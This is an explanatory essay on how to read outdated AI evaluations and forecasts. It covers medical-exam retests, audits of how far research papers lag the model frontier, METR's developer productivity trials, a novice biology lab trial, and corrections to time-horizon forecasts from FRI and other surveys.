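The pass mark is 60% in both countries, so "ChatGPT fails China's medical exam" was true of GPT-3.5 and false of GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. Taiwan's exam ministry publishes its questions online, so some of the improvement there could come from the questions being in the training data, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 30 points.

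Comparisons like these are safest within one study. Luo and colleagues got a score of 88.2% from GPT-4o on China's 2021 exam, but another team got 75.3% from the same model on the same exam, according to Wang, Qin and Wu (2026) in *Performance stability despite iteration*. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores on China's 2020 exam.

### What a ceiling does to a comparison

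Wang and colleagues also ran their own retest, which appears to show that progress had stopped. In early 2025 they gave China's 2024 exam to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and in February 2026 they gave the same 600 questions to newer versions. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 89.3%, up from 87.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.0%, down from 92.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that language models had reached "a relatively mature stage" on fixed exams.

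One explanation in the paper is that the older models had left little room for improvement, as happens on any test where scores are already near the maximum. The effect is easier to see by counting errors instead of correct answers. In Taiwan, GPT-3.5 made 407 errors, GPT-4 made 51 and GPT-4o made 39. GPT-4o's accuracy was only one percentage point higher than GPT-4's, but it made almost a quarter fewer errors.

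Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that doesn't mean the models are equally good. When scores are near the ceiling, a real improvement is likely to fall short of statistical significance. In an ordinary comparison of two percentages, GPT-4o would have needed to make about 35% fewer errors than GPT-4 for the difference to be significant. On the Chinese exam, ChatGPT-4o made 77 errors and ChatGPT-5.2 made 64, but ChatGPT-5.2 would have needed to make 55 or fewer for a significant difference.

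However, the ceiling only partly explains the result in China. DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 92% on the same questions, so ChatGPT-5.2 had room to do better. ChatGPT-5.2 still got 37 of the 214 hardest questions wrong. Its training data run to August 2025, a year after the exam, so any contamination would have helped it. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers had concentrated on cheaper and more efficient reasoning instead of medical knowledge.

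The result is therefore decent evidence that, without web search, ChatGPT-5.2 had little more of the medical knowledge tested in this exam than ChatGPT-4o, but poor evidence that AI in general had stopped improving. METR's time horizons grew severalfold during 2025, and a multiple-choice exam can't measure that growth.

### Failures that persisted

A retest can also focus on the questions that earlier models got wrong. Souto, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, gave 1,041 Brazilian questions to GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. The models scored 81.3% and 85.9%, and missed 92 of the same questions. The researchers then gave those 92 to three newer models that reason step by step before answering.

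| Model | Date tested | Previously failed questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 53% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 48% |
| o4-mini-high | April 2025 | 36% |

The most successful of the three models, o1-preview, still failed nearly half of the questions. The apparent decline from o1-preview to o3 could easily be due to chance. Some of the questions may also have faulty answer keys, which better models would not fix.

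Luck probably makes the recovery look better than it was. Souto and colleagues chose these questions because GPT-4 and GPT-4o had each failed them once, and either model might have passed some of them on a second try. Running GPT-4o on the 92 questions again would have shown how many it could pass that way. Researchers can't always rerun an old model, because companies withdraw them. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was no longer on its developer's website when Wang and colleagues wanted to give it the 2025 exam.

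It also helps to include some tasks that the old model could do, because retesting only its failures cannot reveal new ones. In the Brazilian totals, GPT-4 got 195 questions wrong and GPT-4o got 147 wrong, with 92 in common. GPT-4o therefore corrected 103 of GPT-4's errors but failed 55 questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly. Some of those 55 may be ordinary variation between runs, but a retest restricted to GPT-4's failures would have missed all of them.

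### Whether the goalposts moved

When a model passes an old test, critics often reply that the test never required much intelligence, a habit researchers call the AI effect. Alexander thinks it explains much of the argument about images. He says people keep naming tasks they say need "real understanding", AI keeps doing them through better pattern matching, and the critics then name something harder. A commenter on Caplan's post likewise complained that sceptics point out that AI still gets a harder question wrong but forget that it couldn't answer the easier one six months earlier.

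Others reply that the test was only ever a proxy for a wider ability. Marcus says that inferring mastery of compositionality from five prompts treats what is true of a part as true of the whole. He can fairly deny having changed his standard afterwards. In 2022, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, he called compositionality his touchstone for AI, and that June he told Alexander that the general phenomenon mattered more than any specific prompt. Chen, who had no stake in the bet and expected Alexander to win, also asked in January 2024 how well the bet measured image understanding.

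It helps to check when a critic first raised an objection. If it was on record before any model passed the test, it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. An objection first raised after that may still be correct, but the critic should say what result would count against their view.

Alexander and Marcus were both largely right about the evidence in 2025, because they were defending different claims. Image models could draw scenes that many people had thought would need a new kind of AI, but they had not mastered compositionality, as Alexander's own fox picture showed. Someone correcting an old statement that "AI can't draw what you ask for" should replace it with the kinds of scene a current model gets right and how often it does so. They don't need to decide whether the model understands the scenes.

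In 2025 Marcus found half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he expects such failures to be easy to find at the end of 2027. Anyone who tests this prediction should count the attempts as well as the failures, because an hour of quick attempts could produce a failure or two even with a model that draws 99% of scenes correctly.

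## Reading a study of an AI system that has since been replaced

Few readers can repeat a clinical trial the way they can rerun an old prompt, so they have to rely on the published paper, which may describe a careful test of a model that hardly anyone would choose today. Two audits from 2026 estimate how far research papers lag behind the technology, and both find that the lag is growing.

### How far behind the tested models were

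Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested at least one named model on applied work such as medicine, law, education or coding. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, to read the titles and abstracts, and labelled a sample by hand to check the results.

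Each paper's gap is the ECI score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test, minus the score of the most capable model tested. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The frontier was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap equalled about ten months of progress on the day of the test. The gap was zero for the 17% of papers that tested the best model available. By field, the median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

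The gap between frontier models and the models researchers tested widened by 4.07 points a year (interval 3.75 to 4.45). The tested models did improve, but only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026, well over a year after its release.

### How the assumed test date changes the result

Most of these gaps depend on a guess about when the test took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and just 18.4% of those gave a test date. For every other paper they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the real delay was longer, the frontier was lower at the time of the test and the true gap was smaller. They repeated the calculation with other delays:

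| Assumed delay before publication | Median gap in ECI points | Widening per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The test date did not have to be guessed for 746 papers that stated it and used a model with an ECI score. Their median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. Assuming a one-year delay gives a similar result, so an assumed delay of 180 days may be too short.

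But those 746 papers aren't typical of the rest. Test dates appeared in 28% of medical papers, compared with 5% of coding papers. Papers with accessible full text were also more likely to come from 2023 and 2024. The median gap for all papers published in 2024 was only 2.21 points, probably because GPT-4, the most common choice that year, was still close to the frontier. The audit doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the delay and how much from the mix of papers.

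Publication dates are known, so a reader can avoid most of this uncertainty by using the figure for no delay, which compares the tested model with the best one available on the day the paper came out. On that day, the median paper was 14.84 points behind, or about 14 months of progress. The real gap is probably slightly larger, because the calculation still used the actual test date for papers that gave one. A reader who finds the paper later has to add the time since publication.

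### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

The model a study tested can be as uncertain as the date. In 1,897 papers, the abstract named the main model only as "ChatGPT", and Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found a more specific name in the full text of 189 of these papers. Their assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of the 189 and too small in none.

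Leaving out every paper that tested "ChatGPT" without specifying the model lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 7.49 points. Keeping those papers, but assuming that each used the best model then available in ChatGPT on any plan, lowers it to 2.21. That assumption is too generous, because of the 75 papers that ran their tests after GPT-4o's release and named the OpenAI model in their full text, 46 used a model older than GPT-4o.

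The same assumption affects a result about recent papers. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 33 of those 185 named such a model. Most of the others just said "ChatGPT".

The audit's estimate for model tiers is weaker still. It covers only the 4,014 papers that tested a model when its maker already offered a stronger one released within 90 days of it, so the median gap, 12.63 points, had to be above zero. The median also depends on a single release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit dated exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day window. Correcting that date lowers the median to 8.54, and using the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI lowers it to zero. The 12.63 points therefore mostly reflect one choice that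 researchers faced in 2023, and are a poor guide to how much capability a study loses by using a smaller model today.

### Missing settings and broad conclusions

Even full papers often don't explain how the researchers ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of 524 papers on models that can reason before answering disclosed whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any, and about 1% gave every setting that applied.

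Stronger journals may do better. The audit cites an earlier check of 159 medical papers from leading journals, in which 97% gave the model version but only about half gave the date the researchers queried the model.

An estimated 52.5% of abstracts made claims about AI in general (interval 47.3% to 57.9%). This figure is corrected because DeepSeek missed about a quarter of the claims of this kind that people found. The odds of such a claim rose by 23% with each year of publication. Some of these claims may be reasonable, since the audit counts a conclusion based on a dozen frontier models the same way as one based on a single weak model.

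### Negative conclusions and old models

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers reporting AI failures tend to use worse models, although they had expected this and registered it as a hypothesis before the analysis. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

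In journals, papers with negative conclusions used slightly weaker models than those with positive conclusions, but on the preprint server arXiv they used slightly stronger ones. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than the researchers had planned. But any overall difference is probably under one ECI point, or less than a month of progress.

The papers address different questions, so they don't show that old and new models would give the same results. But a reader who discounts negative studies for using old models should discount positive studies for the same reason. For example, a 2026 paper with favourable results for GPT-4o as a tutor is as out of date as one with unfavourable results.

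### The age of models in medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured the models' age rather than their capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 that named a model they could date, they calculated the evaluation lag, the time between the newest named model's release and the study's publication.

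The mean evaluation lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in mid-2026. Some increase was unavoidable because a model that gets no new releases keeps getting older. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached nearly 11 quarters. Switching to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, tested much older models than most other studies. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). At the pace of those years, the frontier gained about 22 ECI points in 21 months, more than the gap between GPT-4 and o1. The trial figure comes from only 58 studies because few of the records were randomised trials, and the model was not always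 identified.

### Whether slow trials are to blame

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials have a longer evaluation lag than other studies more because of which models they test than because of the time it takes to plan, run and publish them. They found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a discontinued model family, meaning one with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families that were still getting releases, the evaluation lag for trials and other designs differed by only 0.02 quarters.

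That comparison includes only 22 randomised trials, and the researchers accept that it could miss a real effect of trial length. The method also makes such an effect hard to see, because it assumes each study used the newest release in its model's family at the time of publication. If a team began a trial with the first version of GPT-4 and published two years later, the method would treat the trial as if it had used the latest version of GPT-4, so most of those two years would not count towards its lag.

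A model can also be discontinued before the results of a long trial are published. A team that chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023 was using a recent model, but if it published in 2025, it would be counted as having studied a discontinued family. It is therefore hard to tell from these data how much of the lag comes from the choice of model and how much from the length of the trial. The old models are, however, concentrated in a few families, above all GPT-3.5 and unspecified "ChatGPT", so a team starting a trial now could reduce its eventual lag by avoiding a model that is already close to being discontinued.

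### What to look for, in order

Someone who has to decide what an old study still shows can take its details in this order:

1. Find the test date. If the paper doesn't give one, the test must have taken place between the model's release and the paper's submission.
2. Find the exact model version. If the paper says only "ChatGPT", the default model on the test date is a reasonable guess, but it is still a guess.
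3. Check the configuration. If the paper doesn't mention a setting, treat it as unknown instead of assuming that it was off.
4. Look for a comparator, such as people doing the same task or the same people working without AI.
5. Compare the conclusion with the test. If the conclusion is about "AI", rewrite it with the model and date included, and see whether it still supports the point somebody wants to make.

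The study's date is the first thing to check, because it shows which versions existed and how much the best systems have improved since. Whatever the model was compared with needs particular care, because it may go out of date at a different rate from the model. For example, doctors' accuracy at reading scans won't change much in two years, so a newer model's score on the same scans could still be compared with it.

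### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that people often cite as evidence that AI slows programmers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

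The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions than the developers had.

The 19% slowdown is the finding most likely to be out of date. The tasks took two hours on average, about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon, and the best models' horizon grew about 12-fold over the following year. Becker and colleagues warned that later models, or better use of the same ones, might speed up developers in the same setting. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) also acknowledged the risk that readers would take the result to mean that AI tools were generally useless.

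METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and METR (2026) published the results the following February:

| | Original trial | Returning developers | New developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| 95% interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

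METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown, despite the apparently dramatic change among returning developers. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. Lower pay may have made this worse. Some developers also found it hard to record their time when they did other work while an AI agent was running.

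These problems probably made AI look less useful than it was, and METR believes developers benefited more from it in early 2026 than a year earlier. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), describes an average speedup of about 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer. None of these figures is a good estimate for today's models. A fair conclusion is that the slowdown had probably shrunk or reversed by the end of 2025, but nobody had measured by how much.

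The original trial's finding about people's impressions has held up better. Developers who had just been slower with AI thought they had been faster, so a survey of how much time AI saves may be badly wrong. In a survey published in May 2026, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR doubts that the increases were that large. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Better models may have made such estimates less wrong, but the trial is still a good reason to ask for measurements.

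### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models do very well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help beginners learn to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models helped people do the physical work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only 77, chosen at random, could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without their usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Everybody had four hours of training in using language models before the groups were chosen.

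Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains this difference, but with so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. The interval ranges from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed as those without AI to being 2.6 times as likely.

Other results were more favourable to AI. People with access to it got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the interval again included the possibility of no effect. It would therefore be too strong to say that AI didn't help beginners in the laboratory, even when describing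 only the models in the trial.

A more capable model might avoid some of the failures, such as the incorrect genetic sequences and wrong materials that the models often suggested in one task. The best ECI score has risen by at least 16 points since August 2025, and users may also have become better at getting useful answers. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and a higher benchmark score doesn't by itself make an inexperienced person better at handling equipment.

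The results for the group without AI should go out of date more slowly. They show how rarely beginners completed this work with only ordinary internet access. A new trial with the same tasks could use them as a rough check on its own comparison group. A model can still do better than experts on written tests without making much difference to what a beginner achieves, so a new benchmark record can't show that a repeat of this trial would have a different result.

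Hong and colleagues limited their conclusion to "mid-2025 LLMs" and put the date in the title, so anyone who quotes only the title still includes the most important qualification.

### Making studies easier to read later

Gringras and Salahshoor want researchers to report the missing details in a standard form. Besides the system, its settings and the test date, their 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, covers the comparator and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Three items are essential in their proposal, and an editor could reject a paper that omits them without sending it for review:

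- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper claims to describe the frontier, a system in ordinary use or one particular tier
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that setting

Reporting the checklist's essential items would take about two sentences and would prevent a paper on a small model from presenting its results as the limit of what AI can do. But the essential items leave out the test date, which most papers omit. A separate specification for the same checklist bases rejection on the version and the date instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two. Requiring the date as well would add only a few words to a paper, and readers would no longer need the 180-day guess.

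A checklist also needs enforcement. Under CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting rules for medical trials of AI, trial reports should already state the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials may have given the version later in the paper, where a doctor who reads only the abstract wouldn't see it.

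Better reporting makes an old study easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the findings more current. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for access to frontier models, although they didn't measure how much cost affects researchers' choices. They also made a free tool, FrontierLag, that estimates a paper's gap from its DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals assign. Its estimates depend on the same kinds of assumptions as the audit, so they are least reliable for papers that don't name a version or date.

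Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose designing trials so that researchers can replace the model during the study. A hospital trial could test a way of working, such as having a language model draft discharge letters for doctors to check, and switch to a newer model when one became available. The researchers would have to record which patients each model affected and analyse each model's results separately, because an average across the models might not be accurate for any of them. They would also need more patients to get a useful answer for each model. But the trial's final months would test a model that people still used.

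The two trials above already did this in part. Developers in METR's trial could choose any AI tool, and participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models from three companies. A different obstacle, seen in METR's follow-up, is that people may refuse to join the comparison group once they depend on AI. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks so that developers can't hold back the ones they want to use AI for.

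### When an old result still holds

A study's findings can still hold after the AI system it tested has been replaced. ChatGPT-5.2, for instance, did little better than ChatGPT-4o on China's medical exam.

A gap of 3.5 points would seldom be a good reason to ignore a study. But papers from 2025 and 2026 whose best model was apparently GPT-3.5 or older had a median gap of 29 points, more than two years of progress at the pace of that period. It would be unwise to use one of those papers to decide what current AI can't do.

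Whether a study's result still holds also depends on what caused it. A better model may well succeed where an older one made errors of reasoning or fact, but it might change little if the project failed because staff ignored the model's advice or couldn't get the right records into it. A good study often gives enough detail to tell these causes apart. Hong and colleagues, for example, traced some failures to incorrect sequences.

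Someone who cites an old study as evidence about current models should be able to explain why the result would still apply, and someone who dismisses it should be able to point to a newer test or a specific reason to expect a different result. If neither can, the effect of current models is unknown.

Readers also have to weigh a study's age against the kind of evidence it provides. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system to help doctors with diagnosis. A 2024 trial of an older model found no benefit to patients, and a new model scored 95% on an exam in 2026. The exam result is newer, but only the trial measured what happens when doctors use a system with patients, and it tested a model the hospital wouldn't buy. The hospital would learn more from a small trial of the new model, using the old trial's outcome measures, than from choosing between the two results.

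## Correcting a forecast that starts from an old system

People also use old results to predict what AI will do next. Such a forecast combines a starting point (what the forecaster thinks the best systems can already do) with an assumption about how fast they will improve. Looking up a newer result is enough to correct an outdated starting point, but it can't settle a disagreement about the rate of improvement. Someone who expects progress to slow may turn out to be right. It helps to check how much of a forecast depends on its starting point before calling it outdated.

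### How each error changes the predicted date

Suppose a forecaster thinks the best models have a time horizon of h, which doubles every D months. She will expect them to reach a longer horizon, H, after this many months:

D × log2(H/h)

Here log2(H/h) is the number of doublings needed. Going from one hour to eight, for example, takes three. If the best models' true horizon is already k times her figure, they need fewer doublings, and every date she predicts is late by this many months:

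D × log2(k)

The target H doesn't appear in this formula, so the delay is the same for a near target as for a distant one. If the doubling time is four months and the starting horizon is half the true figure, every prediction will be four months late.

If a forecast's starting figure is too low only because it is old, the forecast will be late by the figure's age. A forecaster who treats a year-old frontier model as today's best will predict each milestone a year too late, as long as horizons have kept growing at the rate she assumes. If the model she tried was already behind the frontier a year ago, she has to add the length of that lag to the year.

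The error from a wrong growth rate grows with the length of the forecast. If horizons double every four months but the forecaster assumes seven, each doubling adds three months to her error. The table compares the two errors for someone who starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Delay if the true starting horizon is twice as long | Delay from assuming seven months per doubling instead of four |
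|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.4 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 4.7 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 10.4 | 4 months | 31 months |

An outdated starting point can ruin a forecast for next spring and make hardly any difference to one for 2040.

### A starting point that changed during the survey

In spring 2026, a survey's starting point went out of date while people were still answering the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). When the survey opened on 20 April, the institute gave 1.5 hours as the longest 80% time horizon so far. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes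 for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested that model in March, so 1.5 hours was already too low when the survey opened, although METR's chart didn't yet show it.

The starting horizon was too low by a factor of about 2.07, which is just over one doubling. With a doubling time of four months, dates based on that horizon should move about four months earlier. Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours, which would make the correction nearly six months.

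FRI also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. Extending the trend from 20 April gives these dates:

| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | February 2027 (10 months) | September 2027 (17 months) |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | October 2026 (5 months) | February 2027 (10 months) |

The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At the four-month rate, the trend from the newer figure reaches the eight-hour mark more than three years before the experts' date. The old starting point accounts for only about a tenth of that difference, and for no more than about a fifth even at the seven-month rate. Most of the difference must come from other assumptions, such as that progress will slow.

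### When the panel expected progress to slow

FRI also asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. Comparing the two answers shows roughly when each group expected progress to slow. The doubling times below are those needed to get from the 1.5-hour starting point to each median answer.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
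|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 18 to 23 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 8 to 13 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 53 to 58 months |

For the rest of 2026, the experts expected growth at about METR's long-run rate since 2019. After that they expected much slower growth, allowing at least three years to go from 3.4 hours to eight, which takes only one and a quarter doublings. The two forecasts are medians from separate questions, so together they may not describe any one person's view.

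A forecaster could reasonably expect a slowdown, for instance because growth in computing power might falter. They might also doubt that METR could confirm an eight-hour horizon quickly, since it has few tasks that long and doesn't test every model. But METR had seen no sign of slowing in its own data, so someone who predicts 2030 should be able to say what will change and when.

The old starting point caused a much larger error in the forecasts for 2026. Mythos Preview had almost reached the experts' end-of-year figure by 8 May. If the experts had applied the same growth to the newer figure, they would have forecast about seven hours instead of 3.4.

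By contrast, a correction of a few months makes no visible difference to the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2040 and a quarter after 2065.

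### Checking somebody else's forecast

1. Find the figure the forecast starts from and the date when the forecaster made it.
2. Look up the best result on the same measure at that date, including results published later for models that already existed.
3. Divide the better figure by the one the forecaster used to get k, and move the predicted dates by D × log2(k).
4. Work out what growth rate the corrected forecast implies.
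5. If that rate differs from the recent trend, look for the forecaster's reason.

Both time horizons have to use the same success rate. Mythos Preview's horizon at a 50% success rate is at least 16 hours, and comparing that with the panel's 1.5 hours at 80% would give a correction of nearly 14 months instead of four.

An old forecast is misleading if its starting point was wrong when it was made, or if there has since been progress that the forecaster didn't expect. Its age alone is no reason to correct it. If somebody predicted in 2024 that horizons would double every four months, and they did, her predictions for later dates are still as good as when she made them.

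### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, FRI brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, some of them about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results on four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
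|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One unlikely outcome wouldn't prove much, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Four are more worrying, but the mistakes aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. Anyone who underestimated general progress was bound to be wrong about several of them. We also can't tell from the percentages whether the forecasters started from too low a score or expected scores to rise too slowly.

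The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. A general tendency to expect too little from new technology therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there was weak evidence that the combined forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, extending the trend from a current figure is a sensible first forecast, and a forecaster should have a specific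 reason for departing from it.

### A 2030 forecast that came true almost immediately

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) panel made a more obvious mistake in late 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December, and by the time FRI published the results, GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

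Details in a reader's comment under FRI's article make this less impressive than it sounds. The set contained only 15 problems. When FRI asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model only from three to five.

GPT-5.2 succeeded on five of 15 problems, so the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which just includes the experts' forecast of 14%. The forecast was still wrong, because FRI had asked about the highest recorded score, and a lower score on a later, harder set of problems wouldn't erase the 33%. But this single result is weak evidence of how far the experts had underestimated AI's programming ability.

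The panel's more recent surveys have moved away from capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits such as longer lives. These forecasts will take much longer to check than forecasts of benchmark scores.

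### Disputes about the questions

Some of FRI's critics think its questions, or its summaries of the answers, mislead readers. In one survey, the panel predicted when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, FRI called the superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

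Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of these superforecasters expected an early AI win because of the benchmark's design. The benchmark's human score comes from one exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer new questions, many on data-rich subjects such as weather and sport. Developers and researchers also enter many systems, so one might eventually beat the human score by luck. FRI's full report included these doubts, but its blog post said only that people debated the achievement's significance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are sound and anyone can check them.

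Another dispute shows how hard it can be to agree on a starting point. FRI asked its panel which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slowest, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Critics thought this was far too much progress to call slow, while some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. People who disagree that much about the present will give different forecasts even if they expect the same growth.

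FRI had also asked people what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and reported their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It changed the wording after critics pointed out the difference. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 30%, and so would someone who thinks that result is only slightly more likely than not.

### Forecasts for 2025 that were about right

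The tournament and the panel might suggest that forecasters always underestimate AI, but a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had a better record. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). They predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting point for some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results:

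| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

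Epoch AI concludes that the forecasts were mostly right. That is slightly generous, because Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result was 66.3%, and later raised the result to 72.6%. But the respondents expected very large improvements in a single year, and that is roughly what happened. On SWE-bench Verified they expected too much, even though some of them had reasoned from the old score of 55%. Starting from a score that is too low doesn't guarantee a forecast that is too low, because overestimating growth can more than offset the low start.

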